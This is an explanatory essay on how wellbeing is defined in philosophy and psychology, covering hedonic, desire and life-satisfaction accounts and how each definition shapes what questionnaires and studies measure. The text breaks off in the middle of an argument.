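# Defining wellbeing: hedonic and eudaimonic accounts, and how the definition decides what is measured

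## What the word wellbeing refers to and how it becomes a number

Wellbeing is what makes a life go well for the person living it. In everyday speech the word is mostly about health, as in "wellbeing clinic". Philosophers use it more broadly, for everything that is good for a person in itself and not only as a means to something else. Money is the standard example of a mere means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives pleasure and friendship as examples of things that are good in themselves, though some philosophers dispute friendship. Wellbeing is also called "welfare" or "prudential value". The word covers bad lives as well as good ones, so a person in lasting agony has negative wellbeing.

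Psychologists, economists and statistical offices also use the word, but they work with a number, often an average of answers to a questionnaire. Getting from the philosophers' notion to that number takes several steps, and at each step someone has to decide what to count.

### Good for a person, and other ways of being good

The important words in the definition are "for the person". Giving to charity may be morally good, and good for whoever receives the money, but it may or may not be good for the giver. In *Happiness and Well-Being*, the philosopher Chris Heathwood illustrates the difference between what is morally good and what is good for a person with a student called Korva, who loves meat and is taking a class on the ethics of eating it. In one future she keeps eating meat, rarely thinks about the ethics and feels good about her life. In the other she becomes a vegetarian on principle,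 envies her friends' dinners, sees less of her family and loses some of her health. Heathwood stipulates that there are strong moral reasons against buying factory-farmed meat, so the second life is morally better, but the first is better for Korva. Most readers will probably agree, though an Aristotelian has some reason to disagree, because Aristotelians think that acting virtuously is itself part of living well.

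Happiness is harder to keep apart from wellbeing because the word has two uses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011), "happiness" can mean a state of mind or a life that goes well for the person leading it. Only the second use involves a value judgement. If a survey finds that people in Utah are more satisfied than people in New York, we can conclude that they are better off only with a further premise about what satisfaction is worth. A cheerful man whose wife and friends secretly hate him is happy in the first sense, but many people would hesitate to say that his life is going well.

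The philosophers G.E. Moore and T.M. Scanlon both doubted that the concept of wellbeing is useful. Moore argued in 1903 that "good for me" adds nothing to "good". If pleasure is my good, he said, this can only mean that the pleasure is good or that my getting it is good. The usual reply is that Moore assumed what he had to prove, that plain "good" is enough for every value judgement. Scanlon argued in 1998 that people rarely need the concept. For example, they listen to a singer because they enjoy her, and do not add that the enjoyment raises their wellbeing. But someone weighing a well-paid job against living near her friends does need a common concept to compare the two, and so does a government choosing between several ways to spend one budget.

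### Constituent, cause and indicator

A constituent of wellbeing is part of it, a cause brings it about, and an indicator is evidence of it. These need to be separated because people who agree on all the medical facts, for example, can still disagree about whether health is a constituent, a cause or an indicator.

The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020) includes health among the classic items on lists of things that are good for people whether or not they enjoy them. On that view health is part of wellbeing, but Heathwood thinks it is only a cause of wellbeing. Heathwood gives the example of Giles, who falls into a coma after an accident and dies two days later, with his body in perfect health apart from his brain. If a bruise had made one of his kidneys work slightly less well, his experiences and his death would have been the same. Heathwood is confident that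 Giles would have been no worse off, and concludes that health is good only for what it leads to. By contrast, if Giles woke for a moment and was happy to see his family, that would seem good for him. But a coma is an odd case for testing the value of health. Someone who thinks that health is good in itself only for a person who can do something with it could accept the verdict on Giles and leave health on the list.

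Suppose a clinic makes its patients healthier but they feel no different. The clinic has already raised their wellbeing if health is a constituent of wellbeing, but not yet if health is only a cause of pleasant experience. A statistician might use health as an indicator under either view, just as a smile is evidence of pleasure without being part of it.

Brown and Potter (2024), in *Integrating the Philosophy and Psychology of Well-Being*, complain that psychologists often confuse what wellbeing consists of with what causes it. *On Happiness and Human Potentials* (Ryan and Deci, 2001), a review that shaped how psychologists divide the field, contains a clear example. Ryan and Deci treat autonomy, competence and good relationships as the main things that foster wellbeing, and observe that Carol Ryff and Burton Singer use much the same things to define it. If autonomy is part of wellbeing,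 then "autonomous people have more wellbeing" is partly true by definition, whereas if autonomy is a cause, a survey could have shown the claim to be false.

### Two sets of labels that do not match

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit sorted theories of wellbeing into three families, a classification philosophers still use. Hedonists hold that wellbeing consists only of pleasure and the absence of pain. Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are in fact fulfilled. Objective list theorists hold that several things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them.

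The families of theories answer two different questions. Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, points out that hedonists and list theorists tell us which things are good for people, while desire theorists tell us what makes a thing good for someone. Fletcher compares this to the difference between the Ten Commandments, which list wrong acts, and the theory that acts are wrong because God forbids them. Someone who believed that people only ever want pleasure could agree with hedonists that only pleasure is good for people, and with desire theorists that it is good for them because they want it.

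Psychologists mostly work with two labels instead of three. Ryan and Deci describe a hedonic tradition, in which wellbeing is pleasure or happiness, and a eudaimonic one, in which it is the fulfilment of a person's potential. (*Eudaimonia* is Aristotle's word for living and acting well as a human being.) Most researchers in the hedonic tradition measure what the psychologist Ed Diener called subjective wellbeing, which has three components: pleasant mood, the absence of unpleasant mood, and life satisfaction. Because it includes life satisfaction, subjective wellbeing is broader than what philosophers call hedonism.

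Life satisfaction is a person's judgement of her life as a whole, and she may judge it good while feeling terrible. The philosophers' stock example is a depressed artist who does not much mind being depressed and wholeheartedly affirms her life. Ryan and Deci can classify this judgement as "hedonic" only because hedonic psychologists define pleasure broadly enough to include any judgement about the good and bad elements of life. In *Are There Different Types of Subjective Well-Being?*, the psychologist James Maddux also treats life satisfaction as hedonic. He defines hedonic wellbeing by the balance of the pleasant and the unpleasant, then measures it with Diener's three components.

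Brown and Potter are right to call this a mismatch. A hedonist has no reason to count life satisfaction except as evidence of how someone feels. If life satisfaction belongs with any of Parfit's families, it is the second, desire fulfilment. The Happier Lives Institute suggests that being satisfied with my life may just mean that it matches my overall desires about it. The mismatch is one reason to prefer the finer division in *Empirical Relationships Among Five Types of Well-Being* (Margolis, Schwitzgebel and colleagues, 2021). The paper treats pleasant feeling, life satisfaction, desire fulfilment and eudaimonia as separate types, and adds a fifth for goods that philosophers tend to look down on, such as wealth, beauty and fame.

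### From a theory to a verdict

According to Brown and Potter, psychologists first develop a theory of wellbeing, then develop a measure, and then use the measure to test hypotheses. Between the theory and the measure, researchers define a construct, which is the thing they want to measure. A ministry or charity adds a last step, in which it judges whether a programme worked.

Hedonism is the theory that only pleasure and pain matter. Its construct is affect, meaning pleasant and unpleasant feelings. Margolis and colleagues measured affect by asking people how far they typically feel "pleased", "worried/anxious" and so on. They added three items on quieter feelings, such as being peaceful or bored, since most hedonists count calm pleasures as well as excited ones. To judge a programme, an evaluator would give such a questionnaire to participants and to similar people who did not take part,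 and see which group scored higher.

Each measure differs from what its theory counts as wellbeing. Hedonists care about how each moment feels, but these participants summed up their feelings from memory, and Margolis and colleagues acknowledge that recording feelings as they happen would be better. The gap is wider for desire theory. Participants listed the six most important things they wanted in life and rated how far they believed they were fulfilling each one. The theory, however, requires that the desire actually be fulfilled, and a woman who wants a faithful husband may be wrong about whether she has one. Measuring eudaimonia raises a similar problem, because people rate themselves on statements such as having realised their creative or intellectual potential. Friends who know them well could rate them instead, but that is often too expensive.

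The philosopher Anna Alexandrova argues in *Is Well-being a Number?* that psychologists' routine checks on questionnaires mostly miss these slips, because psychologists test a new questionnaire mainly against similar ones. If all of them measure the wrong thing, their results will still agree.

The choice of measure can change how a charity is judged. The Happier Lives Institute notes that people with high incomes stand out more on life satisfaction than on day-to-day feeling, so a charity that hands out cash could plausibly look better when judged by life satisfaction.

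### The arithmetic of a questionnaire

A rating scale turns an answer into a number. Margolis and colleagues mostly used seven-point scales. To measure life satisfaction, they asked people how far they agreed, from 1 to 7, with "I like how my life is going" and with statements that expressed dissatisfaction. They reversed the scores for the dissatisfied statements, so that a 7 became a 1, and then averaged all the scores. Averaging treats the step from 2 to 3 as the same size as the step from 6 to 7, though nobody really knows whether it is.

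A scale is reliable if it gives consistent results. One way to check this is to ask people the same questions again later. In one study, 252 people rated their six desires, and 188 of them did so again two weeks later. Their two sets of scores matched fairly well, at 0.78 where 1 is perfect. Another check is whether people give similar answers to questions about the same thing. Neither check shows that a scale measures what it is meant to, just as a thermometer can be perfectly reliable and still always read five degrees too high.

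An inaccurate measure of happiness can still be useful for comparing groups. A batch of poor thermometers will still show that Minnesota is colder than Florida, and questionnaires may likewise show that unemployed people are less happy than people with jobs, even if they are wrong about how happy anyone is. The comparison fails if the groups' answers are biased in different ways. For example, French people may describe their lives less positively than equally happy Americans do.

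A correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that shows how closely two measures go together across people. At 1, you can work out exactly where someone stands on one measure from her score on the other. At 0, her score on one doesn't help you predict her score on the other. Below 0, high scores on one tend to go with low scores on the other. Two measures can be highly correlated and still measure different things, as height and weight do.

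Random error in the answers pulls a correlation down, so researchers often estimate what it would have been with perfectly reliable scales:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of the first scale × reliability of the second)

For example, Margolis and colleagues also asked people how satisfied they were with the fulfilment of their desires. Fulfilment and satisfaction correlated at 0.77, and the reliabilities of the two measures were 0.85 and 0.75. Dividing the correlation by the square root of the product of the reliabilities, about 0.80, gives a corrected correlation of about 0.96, which makes the two nearly indistinguishable. However, the participants had just looked back over their fulfilment ratings before rating their satisfaction, which may have raised the correlation. The correction also deals only with random error, so it doesn't remove the effect of some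 people being upbeat about everything and scoring high on both scales.

A factor is a variable that statisticians infer when the answers to a group of questions rise and fall together. In the same research, the questions about wealth formed one such group and the questions about beauty formed another. The software finds the pattern, but the researcher decides to call it "wellbeing", and a general habit of giving positive answers could produce much the same pattern.

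### Three imagined lives

Margolis and colleagues describe three people who have high wellbeing by some definitions and low wellbeing by others. The first is an underachiever who loves sitcoms, and whose days are full of pleasant feeling but contain hardly any friendship or creative work. The second is a monk who whips himself, finds his life unpleasant, and produces nothing an outsider would notice, but is completely satisfied. The third is a creative genius whom everybody loves, but who is painfully dissatisfied because she falls so far short of what she thinks she could do.

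The scores below, out of 10, are invented to fit those descriptions. They are based on the assumptions that the sitcom watcher is content and wants little more, that being loved gives the genius some good hours, and that the monk's self-discipline counts as a virtue.

| Definition | Watcher | Monk | Genius | Order, best life first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure minus pain (hedonism) | 9 | 2 | 4 | Watcher, genius, monk |
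| Life satisfaction | 7 | 10 | 3 | Monk, watcher, genius |
| Subjective wellbeing (average of the two rows above) | 8 | 6 | 3.5 | Watcher, monk, genius |
| Desire fulfilment | 7 | 9 | 4 | Monk, watcher, genius |
| Friendship, creative achievement, virtue | 2 | 4 | 9 | Genius, monk, watcher |
| Wealth, beauty, sex, status | 4 | 1 | 7 | Genius, watcher, monk |

The six definitions give five different orders, and each of the three people comes top on one definition and bottom on another. The third row is the one psychologists call hedonic. The monk ranks above the genius in that row because his high rating of his own life makes up for his days, which are the worst of the three by a hedonist's count. Averaging doesn't avoid the philosophical choice, because, as Margolis and colleagues observe, combining the types into one score commits researchers to the view that each type matters.

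The monk in the first row has no use for pleasure, but that does not improve his score under hedonism. Fletcher describes a similar ascetic, who avoids pleasure for fear of angering his god, and notes that a hedonist must still say pleasure would be good for him. The monk's score for desire fulfilment is less certain than it looks. If he wants to keep his vows, he has what he wants. If he most wants salvation, the right score depends on whether there is a God to grant it, and a questionnaire can record only what he believes.

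The genius's 4 is also debatable, because it assumes that her one great ambition outweighs everything else she wants. Margolis and colleagues' questionnaire gives all six desires equal weight. If she rated five of them at 6 out of 7 and the ambition at 1, she would average 5.2, which is fairly high even though she thinks she is failing.

Now suppose a therapist offers the genius a course in wanting less and being grateful for what she has. She cheers up, rates her life a 7, and stops working in the evenings. An evaluator who measures mood or life satisfaction reports that the course helped her, while one who measures creative achievement reports that it harmed her, and both have measured accurately. Lives that score so differently on different measures are probably uncommon, since the people Margolis and colleagues surveyed who scored high on one scale tended to score high on the others.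 But the scores differed enough that a study's findings could depend on which scale it used.

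## Hedonism: wellbeing as pleasure and the absence of pain

Hedonism, in philosophy, is the view that only pleasure and pain matter to a person's wellbeing. It does not advise overindulgence, as the everyday use of the word suggests. As the Happier Lives Institute notes, a hedonist need not be an egoist either, because she can think that a stranger's pleasure matters just as much as her own. Nor does she have to believe that people always pursue pleasure. If a mother knowingly gives up her own happiness for her children, a hedonist can accept that she was not pursuing pleasure and still hold that the happiness she gave up was good for her.

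Hedonists also understand pleasure broadly. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded modern utilitarianism, listed fourteen simple kinds of pleasure in 1789, including the pleasures of friendship, piety and malevolence.

### Why feeling seems to be what matters

The case for hedonism starts from things nearly everyone wants, such as friends, health and interesting work. These usually make people feel better, and if they made no difference to how someone felt, now or later, it would be hard to say what good they did her. Heathwood argues this way with the example of Giles, who got no benefit from his healthy kidneys while he was in a coma. The argument is even more convincing for pain, since agony is bad, at least in the first place, because of how it feels.

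According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a full hedonist also holds that pleasure is good for us simply because it is pleasant and not, for example, because it fulfils our nature.

In Bentham's version, the value of a pleasure depends on how intense it is and how long it lasts, so a long enough life of very slight pleasure can be better than a rich human life. Suppose a soul waiting to be born can choose between eighty years of rich human life and the life of an oyster, which feels very slight pleasure but can live as long as the soul likes. If the human life contains 1,000 units of pleasure a year and the oyster's contains a hundredth of a unit, the oyster's life is better once it lasts more than eight million years. Some hedonists accept this, but many people say they would choose the human life however long the oyster lived.

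John Stuart Mill tried to avoid such results in the 1860s by judging pleasures on their quality as well as their intensity and duration. He thought the pleasure of reading Shakespeare was worth more than any amount of animal pleasure, because people who know both kinds prefer it. Critics usually object that this is no longer hedonism. If reading Shakespeare is better because it is nobler, rather than more pleasant, then nobility is a second good alongside pleasure. Mill's version is also harder to measure, since someone would have to decide which pleasures count as higher before adding anything up.

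Another objection is that hedonists have to say a sadist's pleasure is good for him, which many people find repugnant. But the pleasure can be good for him and still be morally terrible, and some of the repugnance probably comes from thinking of his victims. Suppose he is the only person in the universe and merely imagines that others are suffering. It is then much less clear that he would be better off without his one pleasure.

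### Two accounts of pleasure

Bentham tended to think of pleasure as a sensation, rather like warmth. Critics reply that eating a hamburger, reading Shakespeare and playing water polo share no single sensation. Roger Crisp, a contemporary defender of hedonism, compares pleasures to colours. Red and blue look different but both are colours, and enjoyable experiences might likewise all feel good in different ways.

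Fred Feldman, another contemporary hedonist, treats pleasure as an attitude. If a woman is pleased that her daughter has passed an exam, that counts as a pleasure on his account, whether or not she feels any pleasant sensation. Other philosophers say that a pleasure is any experience we want to continue.

Someone who wants to measure pleasure has to choose between these accounts. A diver in a deep, narrow cave may be cold and frightened but not want to be anywhere else. She will seem to be having an awful time if a researcher asks how anxious and how calm she feels, but a wonderful one if he asks how much she is enjoying the dive. Averaging her answers gives a middling score that neither account supports.

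The attitude account may look better here, but it brings hedonism closer to its main rival, the theory that wellbeing is getting what you want. If pleasure is whatever experience a person wants to continue, the two theories become hard to tell apart. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman also found bare sensation too narrow. In *Objective happiness* (1999), he proposed that the brain continuously evaluates the present moment as good or bad, and that researchers should measure this evaluation.

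### The experience machine

In 1974 the American philosopher Robert Nozick described a machine that could give people any experiences they liked for the rest of their lives. Someone plugged into it might seem to herself to be writing a great novel while she was really floating in a tank, and she would not know the difference. Nozick thought that plugging in would be a mistake, because people want to do things and to be a certain way, as well as to have experiences. The argument against hedonism goes like this:

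1. If hedonism is true, anyone who would have a better balance of pleasure over pain on the machine would be better off on it.
2. Some people would have a better balance on the machine but would not be better off on it.
3. Therefore hedonism is false.

Most replies target the second premise. The main evidence for it is that people say they would refuse to plug in, but they might refuse for reasons unrelated to their own wellbeing. Some may worry that the machine will break down, and others may feel they ought to stay and help people. The Happier Lives Institute removes the second reason by asking you to imagine that you are the last person alive.

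People may also refuse because they prefer whatever life they already have. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this by telling students that they were already on a machine and asking whether they wanted to leave. About half chose to stay, even when he added that in reality they were rich artists. If people cared about reality as much as Nozick thought, far more of them would have chosen to leave. But attachment to a familiar life cannot explain why the other half wanted to leave.

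In another version of the story, nobody chooses whether to use the machine. Suppose a woman has a happy and accomplished life. Someone records all her experiences and plays them to a man who has been on the machine since birth, adding a little extra pleasure at the end. A hedonist has to say that the man had the better life. Many people find this implausible, and neither a sense of duty nor a preference for the familiar can explain why.

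Feldman suggests that a hedonist could give more weight to pleasures that people take in things that are true. The man on the machine would then have a worse life than someone with real achievements, as most people want to say, because he is pleased about achievements that never happened. But two lives that feel exactly the same could differ in value, so the theory loses much of what made hedonism attractive.

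Crisp admits that the intuition against the experience machine is strong but tries to explain it away. People who aim directly at pleasure tend to get less of it, because they cannot lose themselves in a book or a game. We therefore benefit from believing that such activities are valuable in themselves, even if hedonism is true and they are not. This could well be right, but one can explain away hedonism's own starting point in the same way. Pleasure evolved to keep animals eating and mating, so we would probably be drawn to it whether or not it was good for us. A hedonist will answer that anyone in pain can tell directly that it is bad, but then the two sides are appealing to different intuitions.

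### Adding up moments

Economists usually infer how good something is for people from what they choose. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, show why a hedonist cannot rely on this, using the example of a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters. One gives him an electric shock, but he has forgotten it by the next morning, so he uses both equally often. An economist who looked only at his choices would conclude that the toasters are equally good for him, even though one causes him pain.

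Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin propose recording how pleasant or unpleasant each moment is and adding up the moments. They derive this rule from three conditions. A neutral stretch of time does not change the total. Making a moment more pleasant never lowers the total. And replacing one part of an experience with a better part always improves the whole, whatever comes before or after it. Together these imply that

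total utility = ∫ v(u(t)) dt

Here *u*(*t*) is the rating of moment *t*, which is negative if the moment is unpleasant. The function *v* converts ratings into amounts of good or bad and gives zero for a neutral moment. It is needed because a pain rated 8 may be more than twice as bad as one rated 4.

Under this formula, the order of pleasures and pains does not matter. Some philosophers think that a life that improves is better than one that gets worse, even if both contain the same amount of wellbeing. A hedonist who uses this formula has to disagree, but she can add that hope and disappointment are feelings and so already affect the ratings.

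Kahneman used "objective happiness" to mean the average of these momentary ratings over a period. The ratings are still subjective. He called the measure objective because it combines them by a fixed rule instead of relying on the person's own impression of how things went overall. Totals and averages rank experiences of equal length the same way, but they can rank experiences of different lengths differently. For example, adding a mildly painful minute to a very painful operation lowers the average pain but raises the total.

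### Recording feelings in daily life

The most direct way to collect the ratings is experience sampling. According to the National Research Council's *Measuring Experienced Well-Being* (2013), participants usually spend about a week wearing an electronic device that prompts them at various times of day to answer a few questions about how they feel. This largely avoids memory errors, but it is expensive and disruptive, and it often misses short or rare events.

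*A Survey Method for Characterizing Daily Life Experience* (Kahneman et al., 2004) introduced a cheaper alternative, the day reconstruction method. Participants think of the previous day as a series of scenes in a film and write a short diary. For each episode, they record what they were doing, where and with whom, and rate twelve feelings from 0 to 6. The study used answers from 909 American women who had worked the day before. They listed about fourteen episodes each, averaging an hour, and took 45 to 75 minutes to complete the questionnaire.

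The method relies on memory, but only of the previous day, and the results were similar to those from experience sampling. For example, the women's answers showed tiredness falling until around midday and then rising again, as experience sampling had found with different people. The women are unlikely to have produced this pattern by guessing, because most people would guess that tiredness increases steadily through the day.

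The same researchers also proposed a simpler score, the U-index, which is the percentage of time a person spends in an unpleasant state. An episode counts as unpleasant if its strongest feeling is negative. In *Rejoinder*, Krueger, Kahneman and colleagues (2009) stress that they did not intend the U-index as a comprehensive measure of wellbeing.

Here is the scoring for one invented woman, who is awake for sixteen hours. The positive and negative columns are averages of several feelings, each rated from 0 to 6.

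| Episode | Hours | Positive | Negative | Strongest feeling | Hours × (positive − negative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakfast | 1 | 4 | 1 | Happy | 3 |
| Commuting | 2 | 2 | 3 | Frustrated | −2 |
| Ordinary work | 5 | 3 | 1 | Enjoying myself | 10 |
| Lunch with a friend | 1 | 5 | 0 | Friendly | 5 |
| Work before a deadline | 2 | 3 | 2 | Worried | 2 |
| Housework | 2 | 3 | 1 | Happy | 4 |
| Television with her husband | 3 | 4 | 0 | Happy | 12 |

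The last column adds up to 34, and dividing by 16 hours gives an average of about 2.1. Her strongest feeling was negative during the commute and before the deadline, which took up 4 of the 16 hours, so her U-index is 25 per cent. The time before the deadline adds slightly to her total because her positive feelings were on average stronger than her negative ones, but the U-index counts it as unpleasant because worry was the strongest single feeling.

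Now suppose her worry turns into panic and the negative average for those two hours rises from 2 to 4. Her total falls to 30, while her U-index stays at 25 per cent. Bentham would have objected, since he thought intensity mattered as much as duration. The U-index does, however, make people easier to compare. If another woman felt exactly the same but habitually gave ratings half as high, her average would be half as large and her U-index would be identical.

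Calculating the average by subtracting one column from the other also treats a point of negative feeling as cancelling exactly one point of positive feeling. Someone who thinks suffering matters more than enjoyment should give the negative column more weight.

### Pain as felt and pain as remembered

People can misjudge the total pain of an experience when asked about it afterwards, although asking then is much easier than recording pain throughout. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a flexible tube. In a 1996 study, the Toronto physician Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman followed 154 colonoscopy patients, who reported their pain every minute and later rated the total amount. The procedures lasted 23 minutes on average, but some were far longer than others. The later ratings had a correlation of 0.67 with the average of the pain at a patient's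 worst moment and in the last moments, but only 0.03 with the length of the procedure.

Kahneman called this pattern the peak-end rule, and the disregard for how long an experience lasts "duration neglect". If the rule is right, adding mild discomfort at the end of a painful procedure should make people remember it as less unpleasant. Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tested this in a randomised trial with 682 patients. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before taking it out, which was uncomfortable but not very painful. The researchers did not tell patients which group they were in.

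| | Standard procedure | Extended procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Length in minutes | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Worst pain (0–10) | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Average pain (0–10) | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Pain in the last three minutes (0–10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Remembered discomfort (0–10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

Patients who had the extended procedure remembered it as about a tenth less unpleasant. The two groups suffered about equally, since multiplying average pain by average length gives roughly 99 for the standard group and 97 for the extended group. The figures therefore do not quite show that more pain left a better memory, as people often describe the result. Remembered discomfort correlated more strongly with average pain (0.56) than with either the worst pain or the final pain, so memory did not depend only on the peak and the end. Patients mostly left duration out of their judgments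 (a correlation of 0.10), even though longer procedures generally meant more pain in total.

The difference in return rates could easily be due to chance. It became statistically significant only after Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for patients' earlier colonoscopies, their reasons for the examination and any abnormal findings.

An experiment with cold water is better evidence that people can prefer more pain to less. Volunteers held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. The long trial therefore contained all the pain of the short one and more. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, 69 per cent of the 32 volunteers chose the long one, including 17 of the 21 whose pain had clearly eased towards the end.

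A hedonist should count the pain people felt at the time. Memories matter to her too, but only because remembering can be pleasant or unpleasant and because memories affect what people do next. A patient who remembers her colonoscopy as bearable may come back for another, which may find a cancer early. A hedonist could therefore recommend the extra minutes while still holding that they made the procedure itself slightly worse.

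For short episodes of pain, this seems right even by the participants' own standards. When Kahneman and colleagues asked people to choose between descriptions of a long and a short trial, nearly all chose the short one. The volunteers who picked the long trial apparently made a mistake rather than expressing a different view of what matters.

This is harder to say of a mountaineer who was cold and scared for most of a climb and later calls it the best week of her life. She may have forgotten how bad it was. But she also knows things she did not know on the mountain, such as that she would reach the top. People who think wellbeing depends on a person's own judgement of her life will trust what she says afterwards.

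Kahneman never fully accepted hedonism. In the *Preface* to a 1999 book on the psychology of pleasure and pain, he, Diener and Schwarz urged countries to monitor how people feel from moment to moment, but also wrote that the quality of a life involves more than this. By 2018 he had moved further away, telling an interviewer that people care more about being satisfied with the story they tell about their lives, and that most of them are not interested in what he had been trying to measure. A hedonist can reply that people may be wrong about what is good for them, as the cold-water volunteers were about which trial to repeat.

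## Life satisfaction and desire: wellbeing as the person's own verdict

A hedonist who tells people that they are mistaken about their own good has to explain how something could be good for a person who does not care about it. In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton argued that whatever is good in itself for someone must be something she would find at least somewhat attractive if she were rational and knew the facts. He called the alternative "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". On this view, however fine the singing is, a season ticket to the opera does no good for a man who is bored by opera and always will be.

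The desire theory and the life satisfaction theory both start from the idea that wellbeing is the person's own verdict. On the life satisfaction theory, a person's life goes well if she judges that it does.

### Getting what you want

*Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood, 2014) gives the simplest version of the desire theory. On this version, getting what we want is good in itself for us, and wanting something that does not happen is bad for us. Stronger desires count for more. A desire can be fulfilled without our feeling anything, so the theory avoids the experience machine objection. A man in the machine who wants to write a great novel does not get what he wants, even if he believes he has written one.

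But people often want things that are bad for them. A man might crave a slice of cherry pie, not knowing that he has become severely allergic to cherries. The usual solution is to count only informed desires, meaning what he would want if he knew and vividly appreciated all the relevant facts. The philosopher James Griffin objected that the man might want caviar if his palate were better educated, but giving it to him now would not benefit him. We could instead ask what his informed self would want for his actual, uneducated self. But the informed self might despise him and wish him ill, and if we stipulate that it wants only what is good for him, the theory becomes circular.

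Heathwood prefers to base wellbeing on people's actual desires. On his view, eating the pie is good for the man in itself, but it makes him ill, which frustrates many of his other desires. The same reasoning helps with the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood. He turns down work as a cook or gardener because he has no idea what life outside the monastery is like. If he would have formed and fulfilled more desires outside, Heathwood can say he chose the worse life, even though he got what he wanted.

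Parfit imagined offering someone an addictive drug that gives no pleasure but makes her wake up every morning with an intense desire for more, which she can always fulfil at once. If wellbeing were the sum of her fulfilled desires, the drug would increase it, yet hardly anyone would accept the offer. Parfit concluded that we should count only "global" desires, those about a person's life as a whole or a large part of it. Heathwood objects that some people never form such desires. He suggests counting only what a person finds truly appealing, which would exclude the drug because the addict is merely driven to take it.

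### Choices as a measure of welfare

Economists adopted the desire theory partly for practical reasons, since pleasure is hard to measure but choices are easy to observe. In 1920 the economist A.C. Pigou still thought welfare consisted of states of consciousness, and he used money only as an indirect measure of them. Later economists dropped the states of consciousness and came to treat preference satisfaction as a constituent of welfare rather than an indicator of it. By 1977 John Harsanyi was writing that a person's own wants and preferences are the ultimate criterion of what is good for her.

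If a commuter pays £4 extra for a train that gets her home half an hour earlier, an economist infers that the half hour is worth at least £4 to her. The inference is reasonable if she knows what she is choosing (unlike Kahneman's amnesiac with the two toasters) and is choosing for her own sake.

People do not always choose for their own sake either. Suppose a woman gives up a job she loves to nurse her father. The philosopher Mark Overvold pointed out that if she acts freely and knows the facts, she is doing what she most wants. A desire theorist then seems forced to say that it is best for her, which would make self-sacrifice impossible. Heathwood replies that the option she most wants may still leave her with fewer fulfilled desires over her life than the alternative. This is a good reply, but an economist who assumes that whatever she chose was best for her cannot give it.

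### Desires about distant things

People also want things that have nothing to do with their own lives. Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with what seems to be a fatal disease, and strongly wanting him to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger is later cured without Parfit hearing of it. The simple desire theory implies that the cure made Parfit's life go better, which is hard to believe.

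Overvold proposed counting only desires for things that could not happen unless the person existed at the time. That excludes the desire for the stranger's cure, but it also excludes a football fan's desire for his team to win, even if he wants this more than almost anything for himself. Heathwood suggests that a fulfilled desire benefits someone only if she is aware of it. On this view, the fan benefits from the win if he knows about it, and Parfit would benefit if he learned of the cure.

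This reply implies that a woman whose husband has an affair is not harmed if she never finds out, although many people think she is. Heathwood could perhaps say that the deceived wife misses out on a benefit, because a woman who knows that her husband is faithful has a fulfilled desire and she does not. Whether that is enough depends on how strongly one believes that people can be harmed by things they don't know about.

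### Being satisfied with your life

The philosopher L.W. Sumner thought remote desires counted against the whole desire theory. In 1996 he proposed that wellbeing is a person's authentic satisfaction with the conditions of her own life. To be authentic, her satisfaction has to be informed, so if her partner is unfaithful and learning this would destroy her satisfaction, it does not count. It also has to be autonomous, meaning that she formed her view of her life in the normal way and nobody manipulated her into it.

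Psychologists took up life satisfaction without these conditions. In *Subjective Well-Being* (1984, reprinted 2009), Diener sorted existing definitions of wellbeing into three kinds. The first used an external standard such as virtue, the second used the person's own evaluation of her life, and the third used the balance of pleasant over unpleasant feeling. Diener built subjective wellbeing from the second and third. Health, comfort, virtue and wealth might influence it but were not part of it.

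Diener never clearly explained how to combine the components, as the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack complains in *Subjective Indicators of Well-Being* (2025). Schimmack imagines two people. One scores 5 for pleasant feeling, 5 for unpleasant feeling and 9 for life satisfaction, and the other scores 8, 2 and 6. Subtracting unpleasant from pleasant feeling gives the first person 0 and the second 6, but the first is 3 points more satisfied. The first person therefore has higher overall wellbeing only if a point of satisfaction counts for more than two points of feeling, and Diener's definition doesn't specify the weights.

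Schimmack would keep life satisfaction separate from feelings, because it is the only one of these measures that lets people apply their own standards rather than the researcher's view that feelings are what matters.

### The standard questions

A common version of the life satisfaction question is "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" People answer on a scale from 0 ("not at all satisfied") to 10 ("completely satisfied"). One point on this scale for one person for one year is a WELLBY, a unit that some economists use to compare programmes.

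The Cantril ladder, named after the psychologist Hadley Cantril, asks people to imagine a ladder with the best possible life for them at the top and the worst possible at the bottom, and to say where they stand. Diener describes the 1965 version as having nine rungs, while surveys now usually number the steps from 0 to 10. The ladder avoids the word "satisfied", which can mean merely "good enough". The philosopher Dan Haybron notes that someone might be satisfied with a life she thinks is going badly, because it could be worse.

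The Satisfaction With Life Scale, which Diener and colleagues developed in the 1980s, uses five statements instead of one question. *Intake of Raw Fruits and Vegetables Is Associated With Better Mental Health* used the scale in a typical way, asking people to rate statements such as "In most ways, my life is close to ideal" from 1 to 7. Adding up the ratings gives a score between 5 and 35. Several statements are better than one because quirks of wording partly cancel out.

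Answers to single questions are fairly consistent over time. Diener reports a correlation of 0.65 between people's answers to the ladder two years apart. Life satisfaction is different from mood. When people recorded their mood daily for six to ten weeks, the records correlated at only about 0.34 with their answers to single questions about their wellbeing.

### Plant's argument

The philosopher Michael Plant argues that the life satisfaction theory is really a desire theory, and that it is false. His argument is roughly this:

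1. The only good reason to think that wellbeing is life satisfaction is that each person decides what makes her own life go well.
2. Most desire theories do not let her decide. If every desire counts, Parfit's addict is better off on the drug even if she insists that she is not.
3. A theory that counts only global desires does let her decide.
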